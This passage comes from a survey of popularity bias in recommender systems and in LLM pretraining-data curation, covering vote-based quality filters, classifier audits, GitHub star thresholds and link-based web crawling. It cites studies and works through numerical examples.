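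*Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues, 2006) tested whether search engines make popular pages more popular by comparing visits and incoming links for 28,164 web pages. If people only followed links, a page with ten times as many links would get about ten times the traffic. A simple model in which search engines rank pages by links predicts about 63 times the traffic. Over much of the range, the data showed only about six times the traffic. The researchers' explanation is that queries are specific, so a little-known page about an unusual subject competes with the few other pages that match the query, and its rank on the whole web hardly matters.

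The traffic figures came from people who used one company's browser toolbar two decades ago. A later web-tracking study, *You are how (and where) you search?*, found that the top five results draw around 90% of clicks. This is consistent with the earlier finding, since the model of Fortunato and colleagues already assumed that clicks fall off steeply down the page. Clicks can concentrate at the top of every results page and still spread across the web, as long as different queries have different top results.

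The best recent field evidence comes from Netflix. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 60-day experiment in 2025 in which one group of subscribers kept the existing recommender and another got every improvement as engineers released it. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all titles, which equals 1 if one title has the entire share. With the improved system, the index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. The top 5% of titles lost share to the middle of the range, the bottom half's share barely changed, and people watched slightly more.

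Aridor and colleagues explain this by arguing that a recommender falls back on hits when it has too little information to match a person with something less known, and that better algorithms learn more from the same clicks. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment compares a newer recommender with an older one, not with no recommender, and 60 days is a short time for a feedback loop to develop. The researchers were also Netflix employees. An earlier experiment at Spotify, which they cite, found that personalised recommendations spread listening more widely than a non-personalised benchmark. Barlacchi and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that individual listening narrowed. Both can be true if each listener settles into a smaller niche and the niches differ, which is the reverse of the pattern in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation.

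### Exploration, weighting and re-ranking

The most direct remedy is random exploration, which means sometimes showing items that the model doesn't rank highly to find out whether people like them. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, describes bandit algorithms, which choose between using what they have learned and trying something uncertain. The drawback of exploration is that some visitors see items they don't want. In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, a little random noise sped up the narrowing because it helped the system find the items that hooked the user fastest. More noise slowed the narrowing, as did continually adding new items.

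Inverse-propensity weighting corrects the clicks after the fact. The propensity is the probability that the system showed an item, and each click counts for one divided by that probability. Applied to the two films, it gives:

| | Probability of being shown | Clicks | Weight per click | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 0.9 | 72 | 1.11 | 80 |
| Film B | 0.1 | 12 | 10 | 120 |

The weighted totals estimate how many clicks each film would have got if all 1,000 visitors had seen it. They recover the true order, since 80 and 120 are 8% and 12% of 1,000. But weighting makes the estimates noisier. By chance alone, B could easily have got 9 or 15 clicks instead of 12, which would make its weighted total 90 or 150. Weighting also needs some exploration, because a film the site never shows has no clicks to weight. In a preliminary test with repeated retraining, Chaney and colleagues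 found that weighting could make users less alike while serving them better.

Re-ranking keeps the model's scores but adjusts the list, usually by moving popular items down. The version of Fleder and Hosanagar's recommender that ranks popular items lower works this way, and it removed most, but not all, of the added concentration. Stronger re-ranking is easy but not obviously useful. When their recommender promoted the worst-selling product, the Gini coefficient dropped to 0.45, but a low Gini coefficient doesn't mean that customers are getting products they want.

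### Does a training filter work like a recommender?

Selecting training data resembles recommending in that a score decides which items get through. A collaborative filter scores items only from people's reactions, so it can't recommend one that nobody has tried, whereas a quality classifier scores the text itself and can rate a page that nobody has read. In that respect, the classifier is closer to content filtering, which had the mildest effect on Chaney and colleagues' simulated population. A threshold on votes or stars is closer to the popularity list, which had the strongest effect. The comparison is only suggestive, because a classifier's reference corpus may itself consist of popular sources.

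In several of these studies, personal recommendations and specific search queries spread attention by giving obscure items a chance to rank highly for some users or searches. A filter with a single scale removes that chance because it ranks every page against every other page, regardless of who might want it. Sorting documents by topic first, as the Olmo team did, restores some of it, because a page about rabbits is then ranked mainly against pages on similar subjects.

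The biggest difference from a recommender system is that developers usually filter a corpus once, and the next corpus can start from a new crawl of the web. The bias grows from one corpus to the next only if the filter's choices change what people later publish, link to or vote for.

The hypothetical web from the first section, where a filter that favours large sites three to one raised their share from 50% to 75%, shows how much this matters. Suppose that, before each new crawl, part of the web comes to match the mix in the previous corpus while the rest keeps its original half-and-half mix. The large sites' share of each corpus is then:

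| Part of the web that copies the last corpus | First corpus | Second | Third | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 75% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 50% | 75% | 83% | 86% | 87% |
| All | 75% | 90% | 96% | 100% |

A weak feedback loop adds little to the bias of a single filter, and large sites take over only if the loop is complete. None of these studies measures how much of the web responds to what developers keep. Obvious routes for such a response include people publishing text from language models and linking to sources that a model recommended.

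A corpus can also inherit a feedback loop when a developer filters by votes from a site that ranks posts by popularity. Removing the loop's effects by weighting would require knowing how many people saw each post, which a vote total doesn't include. Chaney and colleagues urge platforms to record what their recommenders did as well as what users did, for much the same reason. Weighting also can't bring back pages that the developer's own filter always rejects, because their probability of being included is zero. The developer would have to keep a random sample of those pages to learn what the filter is missing.

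## Do quality filters favour well-known sources?

Early quality filters favoured the kind of writing that well-known sources publish, because developers trained them partly on pages that Reddit users had voted for. There is much weaker evidence that filters favour sources for being well known. Most audits have examined the subject, style and authorship of the text that filters keep, and few have measured how prominent its publishers are. An October 2026 audit that did measure prominence found almost no relation between a website's prominence and its scores from current filters.

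### How votes came to define quality

OpenAI built WebText to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The designers wanted more varied text than news or Wikipedia could supply, but much of Common Crawl was unintelligible. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues judged that sorting the web by hand would cost too much, so they relied on Reddit's users instead. They collected every page linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma, the site's score of votes for and against. This gave them 45 million links, and just over 8 million documents after they removed duplicates and did some cleaning.

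"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" presents Reddit karma as a rough sign that people found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny", so a joke could qualify on the same terms as an investigation.

The original corpus isn't public, so researchers study OpenWebText, an open copy. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of its documents. That is an average of about 1,800 documents per domain in the top 1%, and about six per domain outside it. The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most, with 1.5% of documents each, followed by the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and Reuters. The ten largest domains, nearly all of them big British and American news sites, supplied a little over a tenth of the corpus.

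It is hard to tell how much of this concentration the votes caused. Large news sites publish a lot, and even before filtering, at least 29% of Common Crawl's pages are on the largest 1% of domains. Gururangan and colleagues also didn't compare OpenWebText with the links that fell short of 3 karma, so their figure reflects both what people posted and what voters liked.

WebText had its larger influence through GPT-3, OpenAI's next model. OpenAI used WebText, Wikipedia and books as the reference corpus for GPT-3's quality filter, so votes on links helped determine which text the filter counted as good writing. The other references also lean towards established authors. OpenAI didn't identify its books, but the authors who appear most often in Books3, a similar collection, are mainly British and American writers of romance, mystery and children's books, such as Danielle Steel.

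### How a classifier passes on a preference

The GPT-3 filter is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. It counts the words and short phrases on a page, multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ is the count of one word or phrase, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. Developers supply the reference corpus and a random sample of the web, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores separate the two as well as possible. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description, using about 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and Books3 as the reference and 240 million words of Common Crawl as the contrast. Their version classified 92% of new documents correctly.

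Suppose two people write about the same village fair, and most of their words leave both pages at z = 0, a score of 0.5. One writes like a newspaper reporter, with phrases such as "the mayor said on Sunday" that add 1.5 to z. The other writes "you'll love it" and "see you there", which subtract 1.5. The first page now scores 0.82 and the second 0.18, although neither has ever received a vote.

Votes on a few million Reddit links affect how a classifier scores billions of pages that nobody posted there. But the classifier weights words and has no information about who published them, so even a famous site can score badly.

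The effect on a corpus also depends on how developers use the score. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists the main variants. OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores. The team behind RedPajama, an open corpus, trained a classifier on the pages that Wikipedia cites and set a fixed cut-off of 0.25.

### Whose writing the GPT-3 filter kept

To find out whose writing a quality filter lets through, Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 newspaper articles published by 1,410 US high schools between 2010 and 2019. School newspapers gave them the same kind of text from many different communities, and they used each school's postcode to look up local data such as house prices and education levels.

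The rebuilt filter scored these articles lower than stories from popular online news outlets. This is the closest the study comes to comparing unknown sources with famous ones, but the students are amateurs, and a human editor would probably have ranked their articles lower too.

An article's subject had a large effect on its score. The researchers analysed 10,000 opinion pieces with a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. Compared with a piece about food and restaurants, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100, and one about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using words such as "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5.

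Social differences were smaller. Across 968 schools, average scores were higher where more adults had degrees, homes cost more, the school was larger and fewer people in the county lived in rural areas. Each factor had a small effect on its own. A doubling of house prices, or a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees, went with a score one point higher. Together the effects were larger. By the study's estimates, a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $400,000 would score about 11 points higher than an otherwise similar school in a wholly rural county with 20% graduates and $100,000 homes.

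All the social factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools, while subject and style explained 34% of the variation between opinion pieces. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first concerns school averages and the second individual articles. The study supports the claim that the filter favoured writing from richer and more urban places, but not the stronger claim that a writer's background largely decided the score.

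The researchers also checked the filter against three human standards of quality:

- **Factual reliability.** Scores for 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones showed no significant difference.
- **Essay grades.** For 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored much higher than essays on any other question.
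- **Literary prizes.** Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and lower than amateur fan fiction.

These results are evidence that the filter measures quality poorly, but they don't show whether it favours well-known sources. Gururangan and colleagues drew both the reliable and the unreliable outlets from a list of popular news sources, so a filter that simply favoured popular outlets could have given the same results.

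### Whose websites early filters removed

*AboutMe* covers far more writers than the newspaper study. Lucy and colleagues found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page in Common Crawl archives from 2020 to 2023, and used those pages to work out who ran each site, what it was about and where it was based. They then ran ten filters on one other page chosen at random from each site. Six score quality, and four check whether a page is in English.

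Some of the quality filters differ only in their reference corpus, so comparing them shows the effect of that choice. For each filter, Lucy and colleagues identified the groups with the largest share of their pages in the top 10% of scores and those with the largest share in the bottom 10%. If a filter favoured no group, every group would have 10% of its pages in each range.

| Reference corpus | Occupation most often in the top 10% | Occupation most often in the bottom 10% |
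|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developer (43%) | Home inspector (31%) |
| Wikipedia | Laureate (35%) | Wedding planner (21%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondent (32%) | Quilter (25%) |
| Reddit links, Wikipedia and books, as for GPT-3 | Correspondent (38%) | Home inspector (33%) |

News and media sites did best under all three classifiers whose references included web pages chosen through Reddit or Wikipedia. The success of game developers under the Reddit classifier may reflect who was voting. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 71% of Reddit users were men and 59% were between 18 and 29.

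Rules that don't use a reference corpus also remove pages from some groups more than others. One common set of rules, from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, checks features such as length, repetition and symbols. It removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites and 19% from law sites. Lucy and colleagues read some of the removed pages and found lists of product names and specifications, probably from sites that communicate mainly through pictures. English-language filters tended to give low scores to pages from Asia, partly because they make errors on foreign names and partly because many of these pages mix languages.

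Two of the findings bear more directly on prominence, and they seem to conflict. All five model-based quality filters gave slightly higher scores to people in higher-prestige occupations. But individuals generally scored higher than organisations, which the researchers hadn't expected because they assumed organisations had more resources to polish their text. A filter that favoured established institutions in general should have scored organisations higher. Prestige and organisational status are only loose stand-ins for fame, however, since an unknown lawyer's website may have no readers.

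### What current filters keep

Developers have mostly moved on from the GPT-3 recipe. One widely used successor, FineWeb-Edu, doesn't use votes. It is drawn from FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens of web text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how FineWeb-Edu's developers asked a language model, Llama 3, to rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, focusing on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the ratings, used it to score the whole corpus and kept pages that scored at least 3.

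FineWeb-Edu contains 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original FineWeb dataset. Filtering at that rate can increase a source's share of the corpus by a factor of about 11 at most. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a more recent model, lists FineWeb-Edu among the model's training data, so the classifier's 2024 filtering still affects new models.

The DCLM classifier, from *DataComp-LM* (2024), uses votes. Li, Fang and colleagues trained it on 200,000 positive examples and 200,000 ordinary web pages. Half of the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, mostly from conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

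The team paired each question from the forum with its highest-scoring answer, or the longer one if two tied. It used only threads with a question score of at least 0, a best-answer score of at least 5, and at least three comments. The classifier counts single words and pairs of words, and the team kept the 10% of pages with the highest scores. Li, Fang and colleagues had also tried Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and a GPT-3-style mixture as references, and chose this one because it led to better models.

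Votes therefore affect the DCLM filter too. WebText used them to select links, many of which led to the same large news sites, whereas DCLM uses them to select answers by mostly anonymous people, so its classifier learns what a popular explanation sounds like. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that raise a page's DCLM score the most, including "Why", "Question:", "Answer:", "ELI5" (the forum's abbreviation) and "Edit:", which Reddit users write when they amend a post. Others, such as "Generate" and "assistant.", look like traces of the GPT-4 conversations.

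*Organize the Web* shows how the two filters change a corpus. It sorts 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text by topic and format, then uses each filter to select the best-scoring 30 billion.

| Format | Share before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
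| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Essays and other non-fiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

Each filter kept 15% of the text, so we can calculate keep rates from the table. FineWeb-Edu kept more than 60% of the encyclopedia-style text and less than 2% of the user reviews. DCLM kept about half of the text from question-and-answer forums.

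The share of news articles, which the GPT-3 recipe strongly favoured, fell under both filters. Some of this drop may be due to labelling, because the study counts long features and editorials as non-fiction writing, a category that grew. Even so, we can't assume that today's filters favour news as much as the filters that Gururangan and Lucy studied.

Both filters also concentrated the corpus by topic. The three largest of the 24 topics held 23.5% of the text before filtering, about 39% after FineWeb-Edu and about 30% after DCLM. Science and technology rose from 4.1% to 15.8% under FineWeb-Edu, while entertainment fell from 8.1% to 1.6%. Li, Zhou and colleagues, who used different categories for their *CuraWeb* corpus, found that the three largest held 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu. Their own filter removed a further 24.8% of documents after the simple rules, and adult content, online communities,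 games and reference pages lost the most. Clothing, which did badly in *AboutMe*, was almost unaffected.

Neither study counted how many websites the surviving pages came from. A corpus can contain more science and less entertainment while drawing on as many sources as before, so a concentration on certain topics isn't evidence that the pages come from fewer publishers.

### Does sounding like Wikipedia help?

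Comparing pages before and after filtering can't separate the effect of style from that of content, because encyclopedic pages may also be more informative. To separate the two, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles without changing the information. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

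All three classifiers gave the rewritten pages higher scores. FineWeb-Edu's average rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two rose by about 0.4. Between 5% and 7% of pages, depending on the classifier, went from failing to passing at the usual threshold of 3. The effect appeared in all 26 subject areas tested with FineWeb-Edu.

Rewriting also tidies up a messy page, so part of the increase may be deserved. To check the original ratings, the researchers asked students to rate 100 pages by the language model's criteria. The students' scores were 0.77 points lower on average, which suggests that some of the bias comes from the model that supplied the training labels. The gap may well be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers had picked pages where rewriting made the most difference.

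Length can also mislead a classifier. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* describes classifiers that partly sort documents by length, and it reports that length isn't the only problem. Even when the researchers trained classifiers on text from the tests they wanted a model to pass, the highest-scoring pages often didn't resemble those tests.

Sorting pages by topic before filtering, as the *Olmo 3* team did, limits the influence of subject but not of style. The separate classifiers for English web pages, science and code that *Beam Model Technical Report* describes have the same limitation. A knitting page written like an encyclopedia entry can still score higher than one written like a letter to a friend.

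### Do well-linked websites score higher?

To test for popularity itself, a study needs a measure of popularity that doesn't depend on the text. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) uses centrality, which also guides the crawler at the Common Crawl Foundation, where Ostendorff works. He scored three million pages from about 533,000 websites with ten classifiers, including DCLM and a faster version of FineWeb-Edu, and took each site's median score. He then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and centrality, which is 1 if both put the websites in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

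For the DCLM classifier, the correlation was −0.08, so better-linked sites scored very slightly worse. *Craw4LLM*, an earlier study that Ostendorff cites, found a correlation of −0.11 between the number of links to an individual page and its DCLM score.

Language distorts these figures. DCLM gave non-English websites a median score of 0.29 and English ones 0.0005, although it was designed for English. If non-English sites also tend to have fewer links, mixing the two groups will make links appear to lower scores even if they slightly raise them within each group. Among English websites alone, the correlation was +0.06. Ostendorff also ran two multilingual classifiers on a smaller sample and found correlations of +0.14 and +0.19 for non-English websites. PageRank, another measure of links, was also positively correlated with quality scores among websites with the same address ending, such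 as .uk.

So there may be a real preference for well-linked websites, but it is weak, since even the highest of these correlations accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the rankings. A positive correlation also isn't necessarily a bias, because people may link more often to better sites.

The study could miss a preference for well-known sources for three reasons. It counts every website once, so a large advantage for a few hundred famous sites would barely change a correlation across half a million. It leaves out sites with fewer than three pages in the sample, including many of the smallest. None of its ten classifiers uses the GPT-3 recipe, which there is most reason to suspect of favouring famous sources.

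A filter can also concentrate a corpus on certain sites without favouring popular ones. Ostendorff found that about half of the variation in page scores was between websites and half was within them, so a filter partly selects whole sites. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, that exactly half of the variation is between sites, and that a filter keeps the top 10% of pages. An average site then keeps about 3.5% of its pages, a site one standard deviation above average keeps about 21%, and a site two standard deviations above keeps about 57%. If all the sites were the same size before filtering, the best-scoring sixth would supply about 60% of the filtered corpus. With correlations as low as Ostendorff's, many of those sites would be obscure.

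## Do popular code repositories and heavily linked websites make better training data?

Popular repositories and heavily linked websites mostly haven't made better training data in the experiments so far. Models trained only on code from starred repositories did worse than models trained on everything. A simulated crawler that fetched the most heavily linked pages first also produced a worse model than one that picked pages at random. In one study, a mixture of well-linked and obscure sites did better than a random sample, but only for the larger of the two small models tested.

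### Dropping code that nobody starred

GitHub is a website where programmers publish code in collections called repositories. Users can star a repository to bookmark it or show appreciation. Some early datasets for code models kept only starred repositories, on the assumption that people star good code.

Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, tested that assumption for BigCode, an open research collaboration. They started with 268 GB of Python, Java and JavaScript files, then dropped every file from a repository with fewer than 5 stars, which left 83 GB. They trained one model on each set, both with 1.1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

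Five stars is a low threshold, but more than 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars. Raising the threshold to ten would have removed only another 5% of the data. The rule therefore mostly filtered out code that nobody had noticed, much as a low vote threshold does with posts on Reddit.

One test measured how often the model exactly reproduced a single hidden line of a working function. The table also includes two of the team's other runs, which help show how much these scores vary.

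| Training data | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Only repositories with 5 or more stars | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Stricter removal of near-copies | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Stricter removal of near-copies, a filter on comments, and twice the training | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Filtering by stars lowered the score in all three languages. The JavaScript drop is unremarkable, since removing near-copies lowered that score by the same amount. Java's ten-point drop is much larger than any other change in the table. The test hides lines from solutions that an OpenAI model wrote, so it partly measures whether other models write code the way that one does.

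In the other test, the model wrote whole functions from written descriptions, and hidden checks determined whether they worked. The share of problems it solved at least once in a hundred attempts fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in each language. This is better evidence than the single-line results, because any working solution counts.

### Was the smaller dataset to blame?

The obvious objection is that the star filter removed more than two-thirds of the data. Each model trained on 118 billion tokens, which, if a token of code averages three to three and a half characters, is between one and two passes through all the files but four or five passes through the starred files. Models usually learn less from repeated text than from new text.

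Ben Allal and colleagues reply that the gap between the two models opened early in training. This is a good argument if the gap opened before the starred files ran out and began to repeat, which on the same estimate happened a fifth of the way through the run or a little later. Until then neither model had seen much repetition, so a gap that opened by that point must have come from the content of the files.

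A third model, trained on a random 83 GB of the full data, would have been a cleaner check. The team didn't train one, and neither did the researchers who repeated the experiment for *OpenCoder* (2024), an open code model. They used the same five-star threshold and two models of 1.5 billion parameters, and the model trained on all the code again did better on programming tests.

In the repeat, the model trained on starred code had a lower training loss, meaning that it predicted its own training text more accurately. The OpenCoder team took this to mean that starred code is better on average but less varied, and they found plenty of well-structured code among what the filter had discarded. On this reading, the filter raised the average quality of the code but still hurt the model. But lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better code. Starred code may be more uniform and so easier to predict,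 or the model may have seen the same files more often.

The choice of tests may also matter. Both teams used short, self-contained functions, which are common in coursework and puzzle solutions that few people star. Training on popular repositories might help more on a test of maintaining a large project.

Popularity is also a weak guide to how tidy code is. *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance* (2026) compared upvotes with automatic quality scores for 265,363 notebooks, documents that mix code with notes and results. The rank correlation was 0.015 for Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style, and −0.079 for a score specific to machine-learning code. Upvotes may still be meaningful, since people may well upvote a notebook for its idea rather than its style, but they won't help a developer find clean code.

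### What developers use stars for now

Recent code models mostly filter source files by their content. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* removes machine-generated code, files full of repetition or raw data, and files whose size or line length is abnormal for their programming language. When identical files appear in several repositories, the team keeps the one from the most popular repository, judged by stars and forks (copies that other users make to work on). Because the files are identical, this can't bias the corpus much toward popular repositories.

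Other teams judge files or repositories by their contents. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a model that scores each file for qualities such as clarity and modularity. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a rule that keeps a repository only if at least 20% of its code files import another file from the same repository. That rule can keep an unknown programmer's working application and exclude a famous collection of unrelated snippets.

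Curators still commonly use stars to select records of how people work on software, such as pull requests (proposed changes to a project, usually with discussion attached). *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports filtering ordinary code files by content, but taking pull requests, bug reports and other changes only from repositories with at least 10 stars. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which turns pull requests into tasks for coding models, required 25 stars and 15 closed issues (resolved bug reports or requests) in major languages such as Python and Java. For rarer languages it required only 10 stars and one closed issue, to avoid discarding most of an already small pool.

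These thresholds probably exist because a pull request is more useful if somebody reviewed it and the project has tests, and projects without an audience often lack both. A source file can be useful without either. The SantaCoder result concerned source files and short functions, so it doesn't show that they are a mistake for pull requests. The thresholds probably lead models to learn how to maintain software mainly from projects that are already popular.

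### How links rank websites

Links are the web's nearest equivalent to stars. Common Crawl publishes two measures of centrality for each website, harmonic centrality and PageRank.

Harmonic centrality adds up how close every other site is:

H(x) = the sum of 1/d(y, x) over all other sites y

Here d(y, x) is the fewest clicks needed to get from site y to site x. A site one click away adds 1, a site two clicks away adds 1/2, and a site with no route to x adds nothing.

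PageRank, which Google's founders devised, imagines a visitor who clicks links at random but sometimes jumps to a random site. It is the share of time the visitor spends at each site. With the usual 85% chance of clicking a link, and n sites in total:

PR(x) = 0.15/n + 0.85 × (the sum of PR(y)/L(y) over all sites y that link to x)

L(y) is the number of sites that y links to, so a site divides its influence equally among them.

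In a hypothetical web of six sites, blogs A, B and C each link to a newspaper and a forum. The newspaper and its publisher link only to each other, and the forum links only to blog A.

| Site | Linked from | Harmonic centrality | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Blogs A, B and C, publisher | 4.5 | 39.7% |
| Forum | Blogs A, B and C | 3.0 | 8.9% |
| Publisher | Newspaper | 2.8 | 36.3% |
| Blog A | Forum | 2.0 | 10.1% |
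| Blogs B and C | Nobody | 0 | 2.5% each |

The publisher's harmonic centrality is about 2.83, the sum of 1 for the newspaper, 1/2 for each of the three blogs, and 1/3 for the forum, which is three clicks away. This is slightly lower than the forum's score. The publisher's PageRank is four times the forum's, however, because it receives all of the newspaper's influence, while the forum receives only half of each blog's. Neither measure depends on what the sites publish, so even if Blog B were the best-written of the six, it would rank last until another site linked to it.

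Common Crawl can't fetch the whole web, so it relies mainly on harmonic centrality to decide which sites to visit and how many pages to take from each. The rankings are quite stable. Ostendorff found that sites' ranks in one release had correlations of 0.85 or more with their ranks in releases up to about 15 months later, so a site that ranks high this year will probably rank high next year too.

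### Does fetching well-linked sites first help?

Ostendorff simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of the pages in a sample from Common Crawl. It visited websites in a fixed order until it reached that limit. Visiting them in order of harmonic centrality collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as visiting them in random order, depending on which classifier judged the pages. An ideal order, which requires knowing each site's quality in advance, collected 4.0 to 8.0 times as many as the random order.

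Ordering the crawl by centrality also reached only 223 top-level domains (address endings such as .uk or .org), compared with 422 under random ordering. For a given budget, choosing pages by links improved measured quality modestly at best.

"High quality" here means only that a page scored above a threshold on a classifier, as Ostendorff points out, and the classifiers disagree sharply. Across 462,494 pages, scores from the DCLM classifier and one of Nvidia's quality classifiers had a correlation of −0.46, so pages that scored high on one tended to score low on the other. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a test in which Reflection's researchers had a strong language model rank about a hundred pages. DCLM's ranking was almost unrelated to the model's, with a correlation of 0.017.

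The two classifiers disagree partly because Nvidia's favours English sites while DCLM favours non-English ones, and ordering a crawl by centrality changes the mix of languages. A crawl ordered by PageRank collected 0.73 times as many good pages as a random crawl as measured by DCLM, and 1.56 times as many as measured by Nvidia's classifier.

Among English sites alone, scores from all twelve classifiers that Ostendorff tried correlated positively with centrality, with a maximum of 0.24 for FineWeb-Edu. Even the highest correlation is still a poor basis for ranking millions of sites, and he didn't test whether a crawler that handled each language separately would collect more.

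Language can't be the whole explanation, because link counts also failed on English text alone. Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *Craw4LLM*, simulated crawlers on 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index. Each crawler started from 10,000 random pages, collected their links, fetched the 10,000 with the highest priority, and repeated this until it had 20 million pages. One crawler prioritized pages by their number of incoming links, which closely tracks PageRank. Another chose pages at random. A third first followed links from pages that the DCLM classifier scored highly.

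The researchers then trained a 411-million-parameter model on each collection, which is a stronger test than counting high-scoring pages. They compared these models with one trained on pages from the top-scoring 10% of the entire index. The scores below are averages over 23 tests, adjusted so that guessing earns zero.

| How the crawler chose pages | Score | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
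| Most incoming links | 0.156 | 69.5% |
| At random | 0.175 | 78.1% |
| Classifier score | 0.213 | 95.3% |
| Benchmark: top-scoring 10% of the index | 0.224 | 100% |

A likely reason links did poorly is that the most heavily linked pages are often home pages, login screens and privacy notices. People link to these pages for navigation, and they contain little worth learning from. Yu and colleagues didn't check this directly.

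In practice, developers filter a crawl before training on it, which reduces the damage. When the crawlers fetched twice as many pages and the researchers kept the better-scoring half, the link-based model rose to 83.3% of the benchmark and the random one to 87.7%. The main drawback of following links is therefore that the crawler wastes time fetching pages that are later discarded. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that a link-based crawler would need to fetch 4.8 times as many pages to match the classifier-guided one.

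The team that built the DCLM classifier had already tried using PageRank to choose training text. According to Ostendorff, they divided documents into five groups by PageRank and found that no group did better than a random sample. The result supports neither the view that prominent sites make better training data nor the view that obscure ones do.

### Sampling a site before crawling it

If links are a weak guide, a crawler can estimate a site's quality from a few of its pages. Ostendorff calls this approach sample-then-deepen. The crawler fetches three pages from every site, scores them with a classifier, and uses the rest of its crawl budget on the sites whose samples scored best.

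Three pages are enough because about half of the variation in scores is between sites. If r is that share, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over k pages:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.5, one page gives a reliability of 0.5, three give 0.75, five give 0.83 and fifteen give 0.94. Most of the benefit comes from the first few pages, so the rest of the budget is better used elsewhere.

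In simulation, the method collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as taking the same small number of pages from every site. The advantage shrank to 1.7 times as the budget grew, because choosing pages matters less when a crawler can fetch nearly all of them. Crawling the most central sites deeply was hardly better than treating all sites alike.

Ostendorff studied 5.7 million sites in one Common Crawl crawl from early 2024 and found almost no correlation (−0.08) between how fully a site was covered and the share of its pages that passed a strict quality filter from IBM. He estimates that Common Crawl had the addresses of about 58 million more high-quality pages but didn't fetch them. Half of these were on sites where it had fetched less than 20% of the known pages. The estimate assumes that the missing pages are as good as the fetched ones.

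The missing pages tend to come from national and regional news publishers and scholarly archives, and 23% of them have .uk addresses. Collecting those pages would probably raise the share of text from established institutions, even if the crawler no longer used links to choose pages.

Sample-then-deepen also makes the classifier's preferences harder to undo. If a filter rejects a page after the crawl, the page stays in the archive for other developers to use, but a crawler that rejects a site after sampling three pages never collects the rest. Ostendorff suggests reserving part of the budget for broader exploration and monitoring which languages and kinds of text drop out. He also points out that a low-scoring site may link to good ones, so links could still help crawlers discover sites. Neither idea has been tested yet, and he didn't train models on the pages his simulated crawlers collected.

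### Mixing hubs and backwaters

In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) asked whether models learn different things from well-linked and obscure websites. Using a method they call WebGraphMix, they labeled every document in a cleaned web corpus with its website's centrality, then trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from the most central sites, the least central sites, or a mixture.

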